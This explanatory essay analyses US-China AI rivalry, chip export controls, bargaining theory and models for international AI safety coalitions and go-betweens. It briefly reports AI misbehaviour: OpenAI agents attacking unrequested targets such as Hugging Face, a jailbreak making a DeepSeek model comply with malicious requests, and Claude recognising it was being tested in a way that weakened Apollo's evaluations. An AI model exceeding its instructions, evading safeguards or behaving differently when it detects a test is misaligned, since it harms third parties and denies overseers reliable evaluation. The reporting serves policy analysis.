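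The table is too pessimistic in assuming that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. Chinese developers learn from American models and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have used it. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. If every month of American delay slowed Chinese developers by half a month, a seven-month lead would allow eight months of safety work instead of four. The ChinaTalk article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing the lead, and might not need an agreement with China to do so. That supports Amodei's view that a lead can make room for caution, but weakens the argument that the coalition must widen the lead first.

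It also matters how the leader gets ahead, because denying chips to a rival can add time but going faster does not. Suppose American companies could build a dangerous system in 24 months and Chinese companies in 31. With a three-month reserve, the Americans can take until month 28. If chip controls delay the Chinese companies by a year, the Americans have until month 40. If the Americans instead speed up so that they could finish in month 12, their deadline is still month 28, because the Chinese companies still arrive in month 31.

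Amodei replies that a company that finished in month 12 would have 16 months to study the system before the deadline. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas today's models are worth studying. This is a reasonable defence of getting ahead if developers can study such a system safely, which Tegmark doubts. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

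### Whether the leader would slow down

No single company can use the coalition's lead over China to slow down alone, because its American competitors could overtake it. If Anthropic spent nine months on extra testing, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would probably pass Anthropic first. In his second step, Amodei therefore asks companies to limit their pace together. He says some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In an open letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a joint slowdown.

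Anthropic's forecast does not include a slowdown. In the 2028 scenario Anthropic hopes for, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, and each gain attracts more allies and customers. The paper says this would give democracies room to set the rules, but it names no point at which the United States would use up part of the lead. Amodei goes further in his later essays, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

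Trump has rejected calls to slow down because the United States is ahead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. His argument therefore depends on a leader that is far enough ahead to feel safe but does not take its success as a reason to keep going at full speed. The September talks on an emergency channel show that a government in the lead will discuss cooperation that requires little of it, but not that it would accept limits on its own models.

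A leader also needs to know how far ahead it is. The research group Epoch AI estimates from model release dates that the average gap is about seven months. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The gap also varies by task and is smallest in coding, which matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, and how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when manufacturing, energy and logistics also count. An error of two months makes little difference to a 24-month lead. But if a leader thinks it is seven months ahead and is really five months ahead, a four-month delay would leave it with a lead of one month instead of three.

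### Chips as leverage

No country makes advanced chips alone. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Anthropic argues that China cannot soon replace this supply chain, and cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. A coalition that controls the whole chain could slow China's progress and ease or tighten its controls depending on China's behavior.

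The history of the chip controls supports the claim about cohesion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that the first broad American limits, in October 2022, were unilateral. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted matching rules on chipmaking equipment only the following year. Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023. A coalition that had acted together would have left them less time to stockpile. But the controls work only if each member gives up sales, and a member that thinks the others are cheating has a reason to start selling again.

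Anthropic expects the lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. But withholding chips helps in a negotiation only if the country withholding them is willing to change that policy in return for something, and Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Selling chips in return for safety limits would use the leverage, but it would also help China catch up, which conflicts with the coalition's aim of keeping China as far behind as possible.

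Amodei's coalition offers chips to countries that join, but members must reject AI-powered repression. Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of already using AI to censor speech and control ethnic minorities. To get the chips, Beijing would therefore have to enter a safety agreement and also change how it governs. The party seems unlikely to accept a change in how it governs, and a negotiator who mainly wanted safety cooperation would not ask for one.

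Defenders can answer that the coalition could have leverage without selling its best chips. It could threaten tighter controls, such as ending the maintenance of chipmaking machines already in China, or sell a limited number of chips and stop if China broke its promises. Because AI developers need newer chips every few years, losing access would soon hurt a customer that cheated. The existing controls are not tied to safety commitments in this way.

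The leverage may also be weaker than the chip figures suggest. NDTV reports that Trump has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but that Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. Chinese companies seem keener on American chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But the government, which would have to sign any safety agreement, puts more weight on self-sufficiency. It also has leverage, because it controls rare earths that American weapons makers need, and American data centres use many Chinese components. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told NDTV that Washington therefore has to "tread carefully".

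### When refusing costs more than signing

A government will normally sign an agreement if that leaves it better off than refusing. The coalition can make signing more attractive by increasing the benefits of membership or the disadvantages of refusing. Anthropic says that productive work with China on safety is most likely when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. A rival with no hope of winning the race has less to lose by accepting limits.

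In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identified the main difficulty when he asked why states fight even though a settlement would spare both of them the costs. One reason is that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and gains by exaggerating it. AI companies that keep their best models secret create a similar problem, because a lead can't influence Beijing if Beijing doesn't know about it. Another reason is what Fearon called the commitment problem. A state that is about to grow stronger has trouble convincing others that it will show restraint later, because nobody will be able to hold it to its promise.

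Suppose two states share 10 units of benefit a year for six years. Each currently gets 5, but one of them will be much stronger from the second year on. If the other state fights now, it can keep its 5 units a year, or 30 in total, but each side loses 6 units by fighting, so it ends up with 24. If it waits, it gets at most 20, because the rising state might give it all 10 units in the first year but will have no reason to give it more than 2 a year after that. The other state therefore fights, even though both would have been better off keeping 5 units every year, for a total of 30 each. The rising state could promise to keep the equal split, but from the second year on it would gain by breaking that promise.

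In AI, "fighting" could mean sabotaging data centres, cutting off minerals or starting a crash programme to catch up. If the coalition's lead were growing, China would be the weaker state. It would have to accept limits now in return for benefits later, and trust a much stronger coalition to provide them. Aschenbrenner's deal relies on such a promise, since he would offer it only once the United States was clearly winning. American promises have not always lasted. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

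The example also shows that defenders are right that a coalition can get its rival to accept an agreement by making refusal damaging enough. If the weaker state loses 12 units instead of 6 by fighting, it ends up with only 18 and does better to wait. But the rival has accepted a poor deal because it had no better option, and it will look for a way out if the balance changes. The coalition would need to keep both its advantage and its ability to detect cheating for as long as it wanted the agreement to last.

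How serious the problem is depends on how much power a lead in AI brings. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If so, the weaker side can expect to keep some bargaining power, which makes the stronger side's promises easier to believe. But Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines. If he is right, a Chinese leader would have little reason to trust the coalition's promises about what it would do after winning. The advantage that Amodei gives as a reason for getting ahead would therefore also make it harder to believe that the coalition would keep a bargain.

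The same problem applies to China. If Chinese companies were catching up quickly, the coalition would have good reason to doubt that Beijing would keep to limits after they caught up. Verification helps both sides, because each can respond before the other gains much by cheating. Slower development also helps, because the balance of power changes less from year to year. Fearon's argument therefore supports the slowdown Amodei proposes, but it is also a reason to bargain before the coalition's lead becomes decisive.

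The security dilemma suggests that China would also respond to a widening lead by racing harder, and the essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring this. Anthropic replies that China began its large chip programmes years before the export controls, and that there is little evidence that these programmes will soon threaten the lead of the United States and its allies. Chinese leaders already want to catch up, so the controls may greatly reduce their ability to do so without making them much more determined. This is a fair answer for a race that depends on compute, but it does not address sabotage or a cut in mineral exports, which need few chips and become more tempting as the gap grows.

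### Who should write the rules

Anthropic argues that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. It worries most about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish others, and AI could do much of that work. This is a strong reason not to sell such governments the best chips, even if chip controls did nothing for safety cooperation.

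The company also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The US government has a stake in the comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

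These tests measure protection against misuse, not control over what AI systems do on their own. An incident at OpenAI helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. The company's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Democratic government is a better safeguard against AI-powered repression than against accidents in AI labs. The 35 governments that endorsed light regulation in June have not promised strict rules on either.

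### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Chip controls hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and a ban on distillation would protect Anthropic's own models. Promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. A joint slowdown would let it develop AI more carefully without giving competitors a chance to overtake it, and Amodei presents the slowdown as a way to avoid sacrificing "commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

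Some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money, including speed limits and outside evaluators with wide access. Six months before Anthropic released its first public model, Sullivan had also called for the largest possible lead, so the idea did not start as the company's sales pitch. The best protection against bias is to check the company's figures against other people's. Its estimate that the present lead is at least several months agrees with Epoch AI's. It has published no calculation for the 12-to-24-month lead on which its hopes for safety depend, and the Institute for Progress's estimate supports only the bottom of that range.

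## Coalitions that a rival could join

Ryan wants a body that every state helps to shape, and Amodei wants democracies to start without waiting for their rivals. An open club might achieve much of both. A few states would agree on rules, publish the membership requirements, and admit any state that meets them, including rivals. At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Supporters of an open club can share his goal and still think that a handful of countries should write the first rules, as long as other countries can join and have a reason to.

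### Why states stay out of useful agreements

The theory of such clubs is best developed for climate change. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus starts from free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of a joint effort without sharing its cost. A country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. In a world of ten equal countries, each would consider only the tenth of the damage that falls on itself, and emissions cuts would reach a tenth of the best level. Using countries' actual sizes, Nordhaus estimates that they would reach about 12%.

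Voluntary groups improve on this only slightly. Two countries that form a group each take account of the damage to the other, so both cut more. But as the group grows, each member has to cut further beyond what it would alone. Quitting then saves a member more, and it still benefits from the others' cuts. In Nordhaus's simplest model, stable groups have only two or three members. Ten equal countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the best level.

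Nordhaus's main real-world example is the Kyoto Protocol. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that high-income countries agreed under the protocol to cut their emissions to 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. In a lecture summarised by IIASA (2014), a research institute in Austria, Nordhaus said that countries left once the cuts became costly because there were "no penalties for dropping out."

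He proposes a club whose members all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested this in a model of 15 world regions. Without a penalty, the only stable coalitions did little more than their members would have done anyway. A low tariff brought in most regions as long as the carbon price was no higher than $50 a ton. With a 2% tariff and every other region inside, the United States would lose $10 billion a year by staying out. Its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to the rest of the world, so the penalty is roughly in proportion to the harm.

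The same reasoning applies to an AI safety rule. Suppose there are 12 states, and each one that adopts the rule makes every state, including itself, safer by 1 unit a year. Four founders adopt it and stop selling advanced chips to states that have not. An outsider loses 1 unit a year for each member that refuses to sell to it. Because an outsider gets the protection other states provide whether or not it joins, it compares the cost of complying, minus the 1 unit of protection it would give itself, with the loss from exclusion. The founders approach states A, B and C in turn.

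| State | Cost of complying | Net cost of complying | Members already inside | Cost of exclusion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Joins |
| B | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | Joins |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 | 6 | Stays out |

Without the penalty, none of the three would join, although each state's compliance is worth 12 units to the world and costs at most 10. The order of invitations also matters. B would have refused if the founders had asked it first, because exclusion by four members would have cost it only 4. The members could win over C by offering to pay 4 units of its costs. That would reduce its net cost to 5, less than the cost of exclusion, and the other 11 states would together gain 11 units from its compliance.

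China resembles state C. Limits on its AI companies would be expensive, and its own chip industry makes exclusion less harmful each year. Two of Nordhaus's assumptions also don't fit chips well. In his model the tariff benefits the countries that impose it, whereas a ban on chip sales takes customers away from the seller. He would also change trade law to forbid retaliation, but no law stops China from answering chip limits by withholding rare earths.

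### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer comes close to a working version of such a club. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 the parties stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and from 1993 they stopped exporting to them. They also agreed to ban imports of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. These rules put pressure on exporters like South Korea, which joined in 1992. Even a country that hadn't joined could avoid the bans if a meeting of the parties found that it was keeping to the limits.

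Trade pressure did less to move China and India, which had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. Both stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the remedy. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer members, who already had a ten-year grace period. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

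The trade bans had made exclusion more expensive, and the fund made compliance cheaper. Nordhaus cites a review by the economist Scott Barrett, which found that very few environmental treaties get countries to do much more than they would have done alone, and that those few include penalties from outside the agreement.

An AI club would have a harder job. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so the limits created a market for some of the firms they restricted. A developer that holds back a dangerous model has no comparable substitute to sell.

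### China and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is closer to AI in subject because its members control exports of a technology with both civilian and military uses. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. China stayed out for three decades and joined in stages.

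1. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
2. In 1996, after a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges, the United States held up loans for American business in China. That May, Beijing promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were not open to international inspection.
3. In 1997 it issued rules on nuclear exports, joined a smaller committee of supplier states, and assured Washington that it would begin no new nuclear projects with Iran.
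4. In 1998 the United States brought into force an agreement, dormant since 1985, that let American companies sell reactors to China.
5. In 2004 China applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the members admitted it four months later.

The members considered whether an applicant could supply nuclear goods, had enforceable export laws and kept its non-proliferation commitments. China had to change its laws and its export practices, but not its political system.

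The largest commercial reward for China came from the United States, six years before China joined the group. Membership itself offered standing, a vote on future rules, and information about sales that other suppliers had refused. These benefits were a weaker attraction than the chips and models an AI coalition could offer, but the American reward had already persuaded China to do most of what the group required. The process took 12 years, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems much sooner.

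### "Chips for Peace"

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, applies a similar idea to AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members of O'Keefe's proposed coalition would make three commitments.

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold its own AI developers to common standards, limited to catastrophic risks. It would monitor the companies that buy the most cloud computing to find out who might be building the most advanced models.
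- **Benefit-sharing.** The states that gain most from AI would help the others, for example with subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members would coordinate export controls and protect their models from theft, so that outsiders could not undercut the rules.

The commitments support each other. A poorer state accepts regulation because it gets something in return, and members can regulate their own companies with less fear that an outsider will overtake them. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies supply more than 90% of the value in the chip supply chain, so they could put excluded states at a disadvantage.

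He would open membership to most states that accept the whole package. A central organisation would publish standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would use their intelligence and legal tools to check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to advanced chips and software.

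O'Keefe accepts that the scheme might begin as an export-control group like COCOM, the Western committee that restricted sales to communist states during the Cold War. At that stage it would be hard to distinguish from a bloc. An outsider would have to judge it by whether the members had published terms of entry and whether they admitted the first unfriendly state that met those terms.

He also wants the states that would receive benefits to help design the package from the start. Ryan similarly says that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting. Involving these states would slow the founding, but they would be less likely to see the rules as someone else's.

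Amodei's coalition would also let less aligned countries join later if they met its standards. The table compares these designs with the two precedents and existing groupings.

| Arrangement | Criterion for entry | Benefits | Penalties | Who judges | Open to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Conduct | Trade, and a fund for poorer members | Trade bans on non-parties | Meeting of all parties | Trade, if they keep to the limits |
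| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Conduct | Standing, information, a vote | No general penalty for staying out | Existing members, by consensus | Published export guidelines |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Conduct, with regime type left undecided | Chips, models, aid | Denial of chips, expulsion | Inspectors, fellow members, the most powerful states | High-risk models, on terms the members set |
| Amodei's coalition | Conduct and regime type | Chips, common defence | Denial of chips to adversaries | Presumably the founders | A later agreement on the pace of AI |
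| Pax Silica | Political alignment | A promise to try to share the AI stack | None of its own, though American chip rules apply | No published procedure | A separate joint statement |
| WAICO | Willingness to sign | Training, joint projects, exchange of technology | None announced | No published test of conduct | Nothing specific announced |

### Pax Silica, WAICO and Beijing's invitations

Pax Silica does not require its members to be democracies. Its members Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) treats the entry of Israel and Qatar into the same American-led framework as a diplomatic breakthrough. The members also have not published any standard of conduct for joining. In Nordhaus's terms, the group has a penalty but no club rule. American chip limits hurt China, but no published step on AI safety would end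 them.

WAICO has the opposite weakness. When China first proposed it, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could join and that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China has kept membership open. On 31 July 2026 Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement together, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That such different governments signed suggests that signing requires little. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the organisation's purposes and principles but mentions no safety duty for members. Nordhaus's research suggests that an agreement with no penalty can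 grow large only if it requires little of its members.

In October the Brussels news site Rapporteur reported that China had offered the European Commission a place in WAICO and that the Commission had informed EU governments. Philenews' *Κίνα προς ΕΕ* (2026), a Cypriot account of that report, adds that no EU country belongs to WAICO and that Washington would regard any alignment with China on AI as hostile. On 23 October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that any official invitation had arrived, according to Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Chinese officials made the offer informally. Regnier said that the EU already worked on AI risks with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, and had recently joined Pax Silica.

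In November, shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China welcomed other countries, including the United States, into WAICO. He said the two powers could compete and cooperate at the same time, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Days earlier, Guo Jiakun had also invited more countries to join, according to Xinhua.

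Neither invitation gives the recipient much reason to accept. The EU and the United States lose almost nothing by staying out of WAICO, because its members withhold nothing from them. By joining, the EU would anger Washington, and the United States would endorse a Shanghai-based organisation whose founding text it had no part in writing. Chinese officials likewise object to Western rules that China had no part in writing.

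The invitations are still useful because American officials could respond with conditions. For instance, they could offer to attend as observers if WAICO's members agreed to a common procedure for reporting AI accidents. China's reply would show how serious the invitation was.

### Whether democracy should be a condition

A coalition that admits only democracies excludes China regardless of what China does about safety. Its members can still bargain with China, but they cannot offer membership as a reward. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be admitted. He wants democratic uses of AI to be a central aim, but he notes that the dangers may cross political systems and that China has shown some interest in preventing a catastrophe. If China succeeds in building its own chip industry, he says, his scheme "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

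There are good arguments for a democracy test. Journalists, courts and employees who can speak openly make it harder for a government to hide a breach. Amodei's concern about repression also remains, because a state could obey every rule on biological weapons and still use its chips for mass surveillance, which an arrangement like the Nuclear Suppliers Group does not address.

One solution is to separate two kinds of membership. Any state that accepted inspection could join the safety agreement, but only states that met a human rights condition would have free access to the best chips. However, chips are the strongest reward the coalition has, and China would be accepting burdensome limits in exchange for much less, perhaps a fixed quota of chips or monitored use of foreign data centres. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, especially as Beijing has been steering its companies away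 from some American chips that Trump was willing to sell.

### A rival on the inside

A rival might join for the benefits and cheat, and the Montreal Protocol has had such a case. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although members were reporting almost no production. A study the next year traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The evidence pointed to factories and did not show that the government had ordered the cheating. Membership gave other states a legal basis for their complaint, but they knew about the problem only because a global network of air-monitoring stations had detected the emissions. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped to locate the source. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so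 an AI club would need inspectors from the first day.

China can also build dangerous systems outside the coalition, without breaking any promise. But if it joins in bad faith, it can do extra harm, because the other members may relax their guard and China may leave with something valuable. O'Keefe warns about the second danger and wants benefits that a state could not keep after breaking the agreement. Access to a model through a foreign cloud service meets that test because the provider can switch it off, but a copy of the model's parameters does not. Chips fall in between, since the owner keeps them but has to replace them every few years.

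A rival that joins a coalition can obstruct it while following its rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so China has been able to hold up India's 2016 application by insisting that members must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also defended its agreement to build two more reactors in Pakistan by claiming that the deal predated its own entry into the group, a claim that American officials disputed.

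The parties to the Montreal Protocol limited this problem through their voting rules. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich members and most poorer ones can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds everyone. The United States and China would probably not accept that rule for technology their armed forces depend on. They might accept a mixed system in which new limits on AI need unanimous agreement, but a majority can update the tests or, without the accused state's vote, find a member in breach.

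## States and bodies that work between the blocs

An open club could include both the United States and China, but none exists for AI yet, and neither country belongs to the other's grouping. Some diplomats and scientists therefore rely on parties that both governments still talk to. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said on 21 November 2026 that his country and many others want to build bridges beyond the rivalry (Yew, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, 2026). Two months earlier, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, argued that countries with different regulations could still agree on how to evaluate models, report incidents and stay in contact (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). The hope is that a go-between can keep this work going while relations are bad, so that it is ready when the two powers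 want it.

### What a go-between does

A go-between can do at least five jobs. One is **hosting**, which gives rivals a place to meet so that neither has to travel to the other. The host needs good relations with both sides but doesn't need to know about AI.

**Drafting common technical language** lets the rivals compare findings. If one country counts an incident whenever an AI agent exceeds its instructions, and the other counts only agents that resist shutdown, the same behaviour could produce 40 reported incidents in the first country and two in the second. Each government might then suspect the other of hiding or inflating the problem. Drafters need expertise more than neutrality, because partisan experts can still write a fair definition if both sides take part.

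**Carrying messages** requires discretion and accuracy. Switzerland has passed messages between the United States and Iran since the two broke off relations in 1980. A go-between would be too slow for an AI incident that unfolds in minutes, so it would be more useful in helping to set up a direct line.

**Vouching** means confirming to one side that the other has done what it claims. **Holding data** means keeping data that neither side would give the other, on terms both accept. In January 1981 Algeria did something close to both when it helped end the Iran hostage crisis. The United States moved frozen Iranian money into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled, and Algeria released it after confirming that the hostages had left Iran.

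Vouching for an AI model also takes rare skill, since an evaluator has to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence because Claude remarked so often that it was probably being tested. A neutral state without experts of that quality could offer only its reputation.

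| Job | Neutrality | Technical skill | Who does it publicly for the US and China on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Needed | Not needed | Singapore, Switzerland, the UN |
| Drafting common language | Helpful | Essential | Singapore, the UN panel, scientists' dialogues |
| Carrying messages | Essential | Sometimes needed | Mostly individual scientists |
| Vouching for tests | Essential | Essential | Nobody |
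| Holding data | Essential | Needed for security | Nobody |

### Singapore

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore and drew up a shared list of research priorities, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

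The list has three parts. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how dangerous a system is, including precise, repeatable tests and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong.

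Song and colleagues argue that some of this work is an "area of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by sharing. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. The comparison works well for filtering child abuse images out of training data, since a company gives away no advantage by explaining its method. It works less well for cyberattack tests, whose results a military rival could use. The 2026 edition accordingly allows exceptions where the intellectual property is sensitive.

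The second meeting, in May 2026, brought in 13 countries and added a fourth part on preparing society for failures that are not prevented. The 2026 list also includes employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, a company that the United States has restricted since 2019, whereas the 2025 list includes nobody from China's largest technology companies. Pax Silica began between the two meetings, so it did not stop this contact from growing. However, neither list includes a US federal agency, while two contributors in 2026 came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body.

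Several of the 2026 priorities match the steps of safety cooperation. Bengio and colleagues call for shared incident reporting, secure facilities for outside testing, agreed risk thresholds, and hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing secrets. Such hardware could do part of a go-between's job, but rivals would still need someone they both trusted to inspect it.

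By the time of the second meeting, Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. In September 2026 it was also considering an invitation to join WAICO, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told parliament that Singapore's overall relationship with each partner was more meaningful than one-to-one comparisons between initiatives. On 15 November Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Yew reports that within a week its media and technology regulator had announced that it and CAICT had finished mapping Singapore's and China's AI governance frameworks onto each other.

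A mapping of this kind matches one framework's requirements to their nearest equivalents in another, so that a company does not have to prove the same thing twice. Singapore had already mapped its own testing framework, AI Verify, onto the main voluntary guide to AI risk from the US government's standards agency. Its officials can therefore explain each side's requirements to the other, which few others can do. But Singapore's rules could overlap with half of the American guide and half of the Chinese framework without those halves having anything in common. The mapping mainly concerns ordinary business compliance, and doing the same for tests of biological or cyberattack capabilities would be harder.

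### The United Nations

The UN can offer rivals a forum that neither of them controls. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which each year reviews research on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss such findings. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity.

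The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointment of the UN's artificial intelligence panel in February 2026. The appointment passed 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

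Pax Silica's members did not follow Washington. Australia, Israel and South Korea, all founding members, aligned themselves with an EU statement welcoming the panel. The United Kingdom also spoke in support and asked the experts to publish their working procedures. These governments risked little by opposing the United States in this vote, so their votes are weak evidence of what they would do if Washington threatened their supply of chips.

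The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 member states could take part, but the United States sent only working-level officials. The consultations beforehand received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A go-between that answers to governments may therefore spend much of its time on development, even if the scientists it consults are more worried about catastrophe.

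The panel warned in its first report that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies for fear of politicising the evidence. That restraint may keep both powers reading the reports, but it leaves every decision to the Dialogue. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation had proposed, in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), that the first two sessions produce a global framework for evaluating the most advanced AI. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called the first session abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

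Switzerland has contributed mostly as a host. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and in July 2026 the Swiss government helped to convene a UN technology summit there. CAICT, a Chinese state body, used the summit to invite organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating large models. This could help cooperation on safety, though American developers may distrust a scheme that CAICT designed.

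### Scientists without a mandate

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) work like the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Tsinghua scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the meetings.

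Each of the five meetings has ended with a joint statement:

- In Oxford in 2023, the scientists called for global action on AI safety.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including bans on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and on systems that help to build weapons of mass destruction.
- In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good and proposed an international coordinating body. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives their suggestion that governments could make access to markets depend on meeting global standards, much as an open club would.
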